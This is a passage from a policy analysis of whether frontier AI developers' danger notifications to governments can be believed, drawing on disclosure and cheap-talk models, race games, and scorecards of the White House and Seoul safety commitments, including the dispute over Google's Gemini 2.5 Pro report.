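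Milgrom adds that the decision-maker must be able to tell when the other side is holding something back, which means checking the claim "I have reported everything I know" as well as the facts in the report. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of facts. The salesman then picks the most favorable ones, and the buyer cannot treat the omissions as proof that he is hiding something bad. Similarly, if an understaffed testing office can examine only 5 results out of 50, a company can choose the 5 most reassuring and plausibly explain that it had to leave the rest out.

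### Silence from a developer that may not have looked

The unravelling argument fails if the developer might have nothing to report. Jiang (2025), in another lecture of *Module 4*, works through a model that Dye published in 1985 and Jung and Kwon developed in 1988. In the model, a manager sometimes has no private information and cannot prove it. Investors therefore give a silent manager some benefit of the doubt, and managers with bad news take advantage by staying silent.

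Suppose there is a 25% chance that a developer has not run the relevant test. Each developer that has run it publishes the result if the danger is below the level officials will assume from silence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sides settle at an assumed level of two-thirds, so the most dangerous third of tested developers keep quiet and the rest publish. Half of the silent developers then have no result and an average danger of 0.5, while the other half are hiding results that average 0.83. Officials who assume two-thirds are right on average, but they overestimate the average danger from developers that have not tested and underestimate it from those hiding results.

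The share of results that developers withhold falls slowly as testing becomes more common. In this example it equals √*p*/(1 + √*p*), where *p* is the chance that a developer has not tested. If *p* is 10%, developers hide the worst 24% of results. Even at 1%, they hide the worst 9%. When a few developers have not tested, a much larger number with bad results can stay silent and pass as untested, and those are the results a government most needs to see.

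A company that describes a frontier model as "not tested" may have skipped a test, run it badly, run it on an early version that was less capable than the final one, or obtained a result it considers inconclusive. These are all plausible reasons for silence, and an outsider would struggle to distinguish them from an excuse. A rule requiring developers to run certain tests by a certain date would help even if it gave the government no power over the outcome, because officials would know that results existed and could ask for them.

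Developers may also withhold bad news because disclosure itself can do harm. Detailed test results may reveal how a company trains its models or help an attacker. Jiang explains a model by Verrecchia in which every disclosure carries a fixed cost, so only firms with sufficiently good news disclose. A cost equal to 0.1 on the danger scale used here would lead developers to withhold the worst fifth of results. Confidential reporting to a few officials lowers that cost. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes that developers give commercial details only to government, and share only information on risks and safeguards with competitors and outside experts.

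According to Jiang, bad news from elsewhere is also one of the events that make firms more likely to disclose their own, because a firm that stays silent then no longer gets much benefit of the doubt. OpenAI's acknowledgment of the Hugging Face break-in fits this pattern, since it came after the victim had disclosed the break-in. But this is only one case, and it concerned an incident rather than a test result.

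The decision to test is itself strategic. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, changes the cheap-talk model so that the sender chooses what to learn and spends resources learning it. The sender then passes on everything it has learned, because it would not have spent resources on a fact it expected to conceal. If developers behave this way, officials should worry less about concealed results and more about tests that nobody ran. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* likewise warns that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may discourage some developers from testing rigorously. This concern is probably weaker for abilities such as coding, which companies measure anyway because they sell them, than for tests with no commercial use, such as whether a model can help an amateur produce a toxin.

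### Pauses and other costly signals

A developer can also make a warning believable by doing something expensive, which is called a costly signal. This works only if a sender with a false message would not find the act worthwhile. Milgrom cites the best-known example, Spence's account of education, in which talented workers study more than others to show employers their talent.

A company can make a danger notification believable by pausing the work it warns about. Suppose a company could gain 3 units of profit from a false warning, through publicity or rules that burden its rivals. If a notice alone is enough, the company keeps the whole gain, because a notice costs nothing. If officials believe only warnings backed by a pause, and the pause costs 5, a false warning would lose the company 2. A company that has found a real danger, and expects to lose 20 in lawsuits and lost customers if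 it goes ahead, will still pause. Officials can therefore take the pause as evidence that the company believes its own warning.

In this example, a pause costing only 2 would prove nothing. A pause would also prove nothing if the company needed it anyway because the product was unfinished or it was short of computer chips, and outsiders often cannot tell whether that is the case. The strongest signal would be a long delay to a finished product that customers were waiting for. A pause also reduces the danger while it lasts, so it has some value even if officials conclude nothing from it.

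Small sacrifices by the sender may also help make a warning informative. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* lets the sender in a cheap-talk model visibly destroy some of their own money. As the amount available shrinks to zero, the equilibria Kartik studies approach the most informative one that cheap talk allows. This gives some reason to expect that a channel requiring a small but real sacrifice, such as senior staff time, will not become uninformative.

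These signals make a warning easier to believe, but they do little when a developer gives no warning. In that case, officials need a signal of safety that would be too expensive for a developer with a dangerous model. A promise to pay for any harm is one such signal. If the harm would be 100, the promise costs a company 0.1 on average when the chance of harm is 0.1%, and 2 when it is 2%. If a company refuses to make this promise when its rivals accept it, officials learn something about how confident it is in its model's safety. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests a milder measure, in which developers pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. Developers could then lose money by staying silent, but no one would gain the power to block a model.

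### Why power can silence the sender

Binding authority makes a warning more useful but also gives the developer a stronger reason not to send one. The earlier numbers show how these two effects can conflict. The argument below is an inference from the models, since none of the papers above proves it for AI developers and governments.

Suppose a developer has found that its model is dangerous. The company would lose 5 by stopping the release. Release would cause harm of 100, but only 1 of that would fall on the company, so it prefers release by 4 even though everyone else would be much better off with a stop. If the company gives notice, the government stops the release with probability *q*, which gives the company an expected loss of 4*q*. Assume the company also gains 2 from giving notice, because it keeps its promise and gets help from government experts.

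The company gives notice only if 4*q* is less than 2, so *q* must be below one-half. Up to that point, more power makes the warning more valuable to the government, which gains 1.9*q*, or nearly 0.95 just below the limit. At one-half or above, the company keeps quiet and the value falls to zero. The government also loses the chance to prepare, which was worth 0.58 when the government had no power. The drop would be less sudden in a real industry, because companies differ in how much they value keeping a promise, but candor could still decline as the government's power grows.

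The conclusion depends heavily on the share of harm that the company expects to bear. If that share were above 5, the company would itself want a stop and would notify the government regardless of the government's power. This is the same condition as a small *b* in the cheap-talk model. Liability law can raise this share by making the company pay for more of the harm it causes. A company willing to pause if its competitors had to pause too would also have reason to notify a government with power over all of them.

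A company's incentives depend on the power it expects anyone in government to use, whatever powers the receiving office has. After the export controls of June 2026 took two Anthropic models offline, no American developer could safely assume that a notice to CAISI would stay with an agency that only gives advice. Officials may promise to respond mildly, but that promise is also cheap talk unless a rule binds them to it. Wolitzky notes that more outcomes become possible when the receiver can commit to a response in advance. Legal safe harbors are one way to make such a commitment. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends them to protect companies from liability arising from their own reports, and confidential reporting in aviation relies on a similar bargain.

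A penalty for silence could also make companies candid again, but the government has to discover the silence first. In the example above, if the government is certain to stop any model it hears about, the expected penalty must be more than 2. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the fine must exceed 20, four times the company's loss from a stop. Independent auditors with access to test results would raise the chance of discovery and allow a smaller fine.

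Fear of being stopped may also lead developers to test less. In the earlier case, where the government gives silent developers some benefit of the doubt, if stronger powers raised the share of developers without a test result from 10% to 25%, the government would see results for half of all models, down from about 68%. This is partly because fewer results would exist and partly because developers with bad results would find it easier to hide them.

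The effect of binding authority depends largely on what happens when the developer does nothing. In the example, a warning exposes the company to a stop, while silence lets it release the model. If the law instead kept every frontier model off the market until officials had seen the results of specified tests, the company would lose the same 5 by staying silent as it would from a stop. It would gain nothing by withholding the results, so binding authority would encourage disclosure. The company would still be tempted to run the required tests badly, or on a weakened version of the model, so officials would have to be able to repeat them.

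## Does competition between developers make warnings useless?

If a developer sends a danger notification and slows down while its rivals carry on, the danger may still reach the public in another company's product. If critics are right that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, even a true warning that everyone believes may change nothing. But with slightly different incentives, the same warning could change what the companies do.

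### Two games

Suppose two developers have each found that its next model is dangerous. Each can slow down until its safeguards are ready, or race to release. The numbers show how much each outcome is worth to a developer.

| | Both slow down | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| Stag hunt | 4 each | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 each |

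In the prisoner's dilemma, if a developer's rival slows down, the developer gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If the rival races, the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better in both cases, so nothing the rival announces can change the developer's best choice. A believable promise from the rival to slow down even makes racing more tempting, because the developer then gets 2 more by racing than by slowing down, instead of 1 more.

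The stag hunt is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Here a developer does best by doing what its rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 by slowing when its rival slows, and 2 rather than 0 by racing when its rival races. Slowing therefore has the higher expected payoff if the developer is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will slow too. Two developers that each put the chance at 50% will both race, although both would prefer that neither did. An announcement that raised their confidence to 70% would be enough to make both slow down without enforcement.

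In both games, a developer that slows down alone gets 0, so competition does penalize restraint. But this makes announcements useless only in the first game. Which game AI companies are playing depends on whether a company would rather race while the others slow down than have everyone slow down. A company that expects the first developer to win a large market probably would. One that fears a disaster would ruin its business, or bring harsh regulation on the whole industry, might not.

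### Would a developer that plans to race say so?

In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann raised a serious objection to talk in stag hunts. A developer that has already decided to race gets 3 if its rival slows down and 2 if its rival races, so it wants the rival to slow down and will promise to slow down too. A developer that really intends to slow down will make the same promise, so the promise reveals nothing about what the developer making it will do.

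Aumann's objection depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth only 1, perhaps because the lone racer would take all the blame for an accident, a developer that planned to race would want its rival to race too. It would then have no reason to promise falsely to slow down, so such promises would be easier to believe.

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) are more optimistic about ordinary conversation. They argue that listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Some people also seem to tell the truth when lying would benefit them. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) reports that Farrell and Rabin suspected talk would lead players to the better outcome even in Aumann's version of the game.

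The experiments in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* give each side some support. Players settled on the worse outcome without communication, and communication moved them toward the better one. But the effect depended on the payoffs, and agreements were fragile in the way Aumann argued. Talk would therefore probably help AI developers in a stag hunt, but relying on it alone would be unwise.

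A developer can avoid much of the problem by slowing down first, where its rival can see. In the stag hunt, the rival then gets 4 by slowing down too and 3 by racing, so it slows down. In the prisoner's dilemma, it races because that gets it 5. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was restricting work on Astra, its rivals could respond to an action as well as a statement, but they still had to judge how long the restrictions would last.

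### Why a few reckless rivals can matter so much

A developer rarely knows exactly what its rivals want. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) study this problem with two governments that each decide whether to buy new weapons. Each government almost certainly has stag hunt preferences and would prefer that neither side armed, but there is a small chance that it would arm whatever the other side did. Neither government can tell which kind it faces.

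That small fraction can be enough to make an arms race certain. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of AI developers would race no matter what. Another 10% would race if they saw a 5% chance of meeting a racer, so 15% now race. A further 20% would race at a 15% chance, which brings the total to 35%, and this may continue until everyone races. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the process can reach everyone under some distributions of preferences, even if hardly anyone would race no matter what.

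They then let both sides send a free message before deciding whether to arm. Baliga and Sjöström find an outcome in which governments don't all send the same soothing message, even though each has a reason to send it because it wants the other side to stay unarmed. They explain this with three types of government. A very tough government always arms. A normal one arms only if it is almost sure that the other side will. A fairly tough one wants to match whatever the other side does, so it cares most about knowing what that will be.

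The very tough and normal governments both send a conciliatory message, because it gives them the best chance of facing an unarmed opponent. The fairly tough one sends an aggressive message, which makes the opponent more likely to arm but removes the uncertainty. When two normal governments exchange conciliatory messages, each knows that the other is either normal or, rarely, very tough. That risk is small enough for a normal government to accept, so neither arms. If very tough governments are rare enough, talk reduces the chance of an arms race from one to almost zero.

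This result weakens the argument that fierce competition means warnings change little, at least when most developers would rather slow down together. But Baliga and Sjöström state that this kind of communication is no use in a prisoner's dilemma. The conciliatory message also doesn't identify the dangerous type, because that type sends it too. They give the example of Britain's 1935 naval agreement with Germany, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one. Hitler did not intend to respect it. Similarly, a soothing statement from a reckless AI company would look just like one from a careful company.

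### When a warning tells rivals too much

A public danger notification also reveals that a developer has built something powerful. Rivals may respond to that news more than to the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to develop transformative AI in which extra information about capability can raise the risk of disaster.

Each team in the model has a capability drawn at random from 0 up to a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose precautions of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A larger *µ* means that capability matters more to who wins and cutting corners matters less. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it does not care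 who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The table applies their formulas to three cases.

| Teams | Maximum capability (*µ*) | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, but companies that test their own AI systems can hardly remain ignorant, so the practical comparison is between the last two columns. When the teams are bitter rivals, as in the first row, open knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy. When they mind losing less and cutting corners matters more, as in the second row, openness is safer.

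With full information, the leader bases its precautions on its lead over the second-place team. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a precaution level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If it is at least 1 ahead, it can take full precautions. News that the race is close therefore leads it to take fewer precautions, and news of a large lead lets it take more. With private information, the danger comes from weak teams that skimp on precautions because they expect to be behind.

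Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins by adding luck to a race between two states. They vary how decisive a lead is. A state that is 0.5 ahead wins about 62% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and about 95% of the time at 6. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In their main illustration, private knowledge becomes safer at a decisiveness of about 6. When luck matters more, two states that discover they are nearly tied have less to gain by cutting corners.

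The historical cases show that information about a rival can either calm a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, American officials believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about production. The United States began a rapid buildup. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would have calmed that race. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the news spurred the American program, which was close behind and launched its first satellite within four months.

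The Khrushchev case is a reason to doubt that developers will warn freely, because even an exaggerated claim of capability can speed up a rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states use a technology before learning how to make it safe, raises another difficulty. In the model, if the competitors are only moderately hostile, a state that is behind holds back from using the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A long pause by the leader may let it catch up.

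Neither race model includes a government that receives warnings, and the information in both is about capability rather than danger. Still, they suggest that a public warning might be worse than useless in a close and decisive race, because rivals would learn how near they are to the front. A confidential notice to a few officials would avoid most of this harm, but it wouldn't help coordinate a slowdown unless the officials passed something on.

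### Promises that someone can punish

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) ask whether developers could make voluntary promises work in a race. They use an evolutionary model of 100 developers, each following a fixed strategy rather than reasoning its way to the best one. Developers tend to copy others that earn more, and occasionally try a strategy at random. The researchers use the model to find which strategies prevail in the long run.

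Pairs of developers race over many rounds. Safe work has a cost and moves a developer forward one step per round. Unsafe work costs nothing and moves it 1.5 steps, but risks a disaster that wipes out that developer's own gains. The winner receives a prize of 10,000, which the two developers share if they finish together.

With these settings, if the risk of disaster is below about 33%, the developers earn more on average when they all race. If it is above about 78%, safe development prevails without intervention. Han and colleagues call the range between those values the dilemma zone. There, the developers would be better off if they all developed safely, but unsafe development takes over without promises or sanctions.

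The table shows the average payoff per round in that zone, calculated from the model's settings and allowing for the chance of a disaster.

| Risk of disaster from unsafe work | Both safe | One unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 51 each | 61 for the unsafe one, 1 for the other | 31 each |
| 70% | 51 each | 46 for the unsafe one, 1 for the other | 23 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is 60% but a stag hunt when it is 70%, because at 70% a developer facing a safe rival does better by staying safe. Han and colleagues do not draw this comparison, but it matters for danger notifications because the claim that no announcement helps in a prisoner's dilemma assumes that the announcement does not change the payoffs. If a warning raises both developers' estimate of the risk from 60% to 70%, they will believe they are in a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

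A warning does not solve the problem by itself. At 70%, a developer would still slow down only if it were about 81% sure that its rival would too. The change also happens only because unsafe developers in the model lose their own winnings. If most of the harm fell on other people, a warning would affect the developers' payoffs much less.

Han and colleagues then let developers promise to be safe before the race begins. The promise takes effect only if both sides make it. Developers can follow one of five strategies. The first two are to stay outside the agreement and either always work safely or always work unsafely. The third is to promise safety and then cheat. The fourth is to keep the promise but leave punishing cheats to others. The fifth is to keep the promise and punish a partner that breaks it, but work unsafely with anyone who refuses to promise.

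In the model, punishment slows down a developer that breaks its promise. In one version, the betrayed partner imposes the punishment and also loses some speed. In the other, an outside institution imposes it, and Han and colleagues give the European Union and the United Nations as examples. Neither the partner nor the institution can punish a developer that openly refused to promise.

When punishment slows the cheat a lot and the punisher only a little, the fifth strategy prevails in the first part of the dilemma zone. Openly unsafe developers do badly there because would-be cooperators refuse to be exploited. At higher risks, developers that are safe without any agreement take over. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive. The institutional version gives similar results, though they are weaker in the dilemma zone when the penalty is smaller.

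If nobody can punish a false promise, it changes none of the payoffs. At a risk of 60%, the cheat gets 61 and the partner who trusted it gets 1. This supports the critics' doubts about promises that a developer can break or rewrite freely. But the model also weakens their case for binding authority as the only remedy, because competitors can impose its penalties, which apply only to developers that chose to make a promise. In the model, punishing every unsafe developer also discouraged risk-taking even where the risk was low enough for the developers to benefit.

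It is harder to see how an AI company would slow down a rival that had cheated. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the rival's public reputation or using legal contracts. They also assume that the partner finds out about the cheating, which for unreleased AI models would require something like an outside auditor.

### How people behave in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar race for money. They recruited 471 participants online and analyzed the choices of 338. Each played one of two companies competing for technological supremacy and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Unsafe development again moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, and it paid more per round. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.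 The leader at the end won a prize worth £2.

A winner who had worked unsafely might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. This risk rose with how often the player had chosen unsafe work, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. From the second round on, players chose unsafe work 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the 90% group would choose unsafe work less often than the 60% group, and that people's general taste for risk would predict their choices, but the results supported neither prediction.

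The rival's previous choice mattered more. In one of Fernández Domingos and Han's main analyses, the odds that a player would choose unsafe work were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and in the statistical model they had planned, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who were behind tended to take more risks, but the size and direction of the effect depended on their own choice in the previous round.

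Every player knew the exact maximum risk, which is more information than a danger notification could provide. Raising that risk from 10% to 60% reduced unsafe choices by only 8 percentage points, and raising it further had no measurable effect. This supports the premise that competition can overwhelm concern about danger. But players who respond to each other may also slow down when a rival does, so restraint could spread as recklessness does if it is signaled believably. The experiment could not test this directly because players could not send messages. They also risked only their own winnings, in a race that took minutes.

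Fernández Domingos and Han cite newer models by Polborn (2025) and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) as showing that competition and uncertainty can encourage risky deployment or too little spending on safety. So the direction of the theory has changed little since 2013, but there is still very little evidence on how warnings affect a race.

### What the models leave out

Real companies face costs that these games mostly leave out. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a developer that races after finding a danger expects to lose more than 2 through lawsuits or lost customers. Racing alone is then worth less than 3 and racing together less than −1, so slowing down is better whatever the rival does. A danger notification might raise this cost, because the company would struggle to deny later that it knew about the danger.

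Customers could have a similar effect if they refused to buy a model without evidence that it was safe. Han and colleagues contrast AI with vaccines, where a developer earns nothing until it has shown the authorities that its product is safe. An AI developer can usually release its model and start earning without doing so.

The number of competitors also matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually raises the risk (see the last row of the results table). Only a few companies work at the frontier of AI, so they can more easily watch one another and notice who has broken a promise. But with so few companies, one that is determined to race can undo the restraint of all the others. Anthropic has used that reasoning to explain why it would not pause alone.

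A government could also mediate between developers in these games. If two developers each told officials in confidence that they would slow down provided the other did, the officials could bring them together without revealing how capable either model was. Baliga and Sjöström leave open whether a mediator would help when aggressive players are common. A later paper, *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjostrom, 2008), models a large country and a smaller one that may be seeking weapons. It finds that cheap talk can trigger inspections when inspections are most useful to the large country. Danger notifications might likewise help officials decide where to send auditors.

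The most important omission is probably that AI companies deal with one another repeatedly. Suppose the two developers in the prisoner's dilemma play repeated rounds, and each slows down until the other races, after which both race forever. A developer that races now gets a payoff of 5 once and then 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. Racing first leaves it no better off if the chance of another round is at least 50%. If the rival needs an extra round to notice, that threshold rises to about 71%. Information can therefore support restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, if it arrives quickly and rivals believe it.

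A company that expects one breakthrough to settle the race has little reason to care about later rounds. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain that might still hold, in which the side that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards of winning are high, it can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between them.

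Repeated dealings also let a developer build a reputation. If it has kept its earlier promises, it has more to lose by breaking the next one, and its rivals and the government have more reason to believe it. If companies break promises without consequences, officials and competitors will learn to ignore their promises.

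## Have AI companies kept their voluntary promises to governments?

A company can build a reputation for honest warnings only if outsiders can tell whether it kept its earlier promises. AI companies have made two large sets of promises to governments, at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. Their record is mixed. Public evidence suggests it is particularly weak on sharing information about risks with governments, the promise most like a danger notification.

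### What the companies signed

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They agreed to test their models for severe dangers, share information with governments and one another, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also agreed to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society and use AI to tackle major social problems.

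The information the companies agreed to share included dangerous and emerging abilities, so the agreement was an early and very loose promise to send danger notifications. But the July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company slightly behind the leaders could release a very capable model that the commitments didn't cover. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. The White House didn't set up a way to check what the companies did under either version.

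The Seoul commitments dealt more directly with dangerous models. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies were to publish the details before the next summit, in France in February 2025. METR records that four more companies have since joined the original 16.

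The Seoul signatories made a promise of openness that outsiders could check, but they did not agree to answer to anyone. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that no forum exists to which AI laboratories must justify their safety decisions.

### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of the White House promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI and ethics. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits which staff can reach its model weights. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every question, using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

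The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, then Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better. If they are right, some high-scoring companies had promised what they were already doing.

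Companies scored highest on labeling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%. Several earned full marks automatically because they made no models of that kind, but the eight that made them averaged 84%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging about 17%, and 11 scored zero.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public proof that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Some of the 11 companies hardly develop their own models, and others may have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. Apart from the commitment to publish reports, the companies had never promised to make such evidence public.

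The method could also produce generous scores. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They did this to treat every company alike, because the commitments didn't say how much protection was enough.

### Scoring the Seoul promises

The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, graded the original 16 Seoul signatories soon after the February 2025 deadline. It found that ten had not publicly done everything they had promised. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Even companies that published a framework on time often left their thresholds vague.

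The companies' record looks better by a simple count of documents. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 of the 20 signatories as having published a safety framework by late 2025, including 10 of the original 16. Of the other eight, six had published nothing, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored what those 12 documents commit the companies to do, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria were demanding for such a young field, but higher scores were achievable, since a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

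The study graded what the frameworks say rather than what the companies did, so the low scores do not mean that companies broke their promises. It also found that the wording is often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its word. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, so a company could usually skip those steps without breaking a promise.

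The newest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

These grades are a poor measure of whether companies keep their promises. They also reflect things like military work and scores on safety tests. Two of the nine companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, never signed the Seoul commitments. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies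 whose customers can modify the models and add their own safety controls.

The evidence behind the grades is more useful than the grades. For example, it shows that Mistral and Z.ai (which signed at Seoul under the name Zhipu) still had not published a safety framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On March 25, 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental free for anyone to use. It published nothing about the model's safety tests, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development. Transformer noted at the time that Google had promised in the White House commitments to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases" within their scope. Fortune (2025) judged that the model was almost certainly covered, because Google presented it as its most capable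 yet and said it led common benchmarks by wide margins.

Google's first defense came on April 3, when its head of product for Gemini said the company had not published a model card (a summary of a model's tests and limits) because it considered the release "experimental".

On April 16, Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). In it, Google said that a detailed technical report would follow once the whole 2.5 series was generally available, and that a report on dangerous abilities was "coming soon". An AI governance expert told Fortune that the information about safety tests was "meager". Google replied that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

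Google published the fuller results on April 28 in a 17-page document. According to TIME, Google concluded that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. By then, the public had been using the model for almost five weeks.

The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them. Google had also not answered Fortune's questions about the UK AI Security Institute, so outsiders could not tell whether a government had examined the model. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British legislators signed an open letter on August 29 accusing the company of violating its safety commitments. PauseAI, which published the letter, argued in its background paper that the late report broke the "spirit" of the first Seoul commitment, and that Google explicitly broke the eighth by not stating whether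 governments took part in its safety testing.

Google DeepMind then told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK institute and with outside experts, including Apollo Research and Dreadnode.

The defense that the model was "experimental" is weak, because the label did not limit who could use the model or what they could do with it. But the White House pledge to publish reports did not require them on the day of release, so it is fairer to call Google's report late than to say Google never kept the promise. The complaint about outside testers is stronger, because Google gave a direct answer only after five months and a letter from 60 legislators. That answer also leaves open when the institute received the model. If it was only after March 25, the institute could not have warned anyone before the public had access.

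Google's tests found no dangerous level of ability, so there is no sign that the delay caused harm. A similar delay in a danger notification could leave officials with weeks less to prepare.

Public pressure eventually produced the report and the names of some testers, which supports the argument that concern for reputation can make a company keep a promise. But the pressure worked because everyone could see that the report was missing, and the public would not know if a confidential notice were missing.

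### Kept, late, vague and broken

The scorecards and the Gemini dispute suggest that critics and defenders of voluntary promises can both find examples to support their views. Whether companies keep a promise depends a good deal on the kind of promise.

| Outcome | Example | Why it belongs here |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | All 16 White House signatories described what their models can do | The evidence is public, and companies also need it to sell their products |
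| Late | Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | It appeared after the release, and the pledge set no date |
| Too vague to judge | The White House promise to empower trust and safety teams | Nobody defined how much power was enough |
| No public evidence | Protection of model weights at 11 White House signatories | Some may keep their measures secret, and others have few models to protect |
| Broken | Safety frameworks from Mistral and Z.ai | The promise had a deadline, and neither company had published a framework 16 months later |

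Few promises fall clearly into the last row because few were precise enough. In Seoul, companies promised to publish a framework by a set date, so anyone could check whether they had. Wang and colleagues recommend writing future commitments the same way, with a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that each company publish a report after six months on what it has done.

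A company can also withdraw a promise before having to keep it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. Withdrawing a pledge is arguably more honest than ignoring it, but a government that relied on the pledge is no better protected.

### Did companies do better at informing governments?

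The companies did worse at sharing information with the government, as far as the public can see. Wang and colleagues gave only OpenAI and Anthropic credit for doing so. On average, between eight and nine of the 16 companies received credit on each question in the study. Nine received credit for sharing information with other companies. All 16 received credit for joining a forum where members could share information, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI.

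The two successes, OpenAI and Anthropic, earned credit by signing agreements that let the US institute test their models, but the study had no evidence that either had given a specific warning. Another company might have briefed officials privately every week and still scored zero. Because a good danger notification would often be confidential, the study's evidence is weakest on this promise.

Companies also disagree about what the promise meant. Meta claimed it kept the promise by publishing information about its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues rejected this claim because they counted only information beyond what the public receives. Their reading makes more sense for a warning about a dangerous model, since parts of the warning may be unsafe to publish, but the White House text did not settle the matter.

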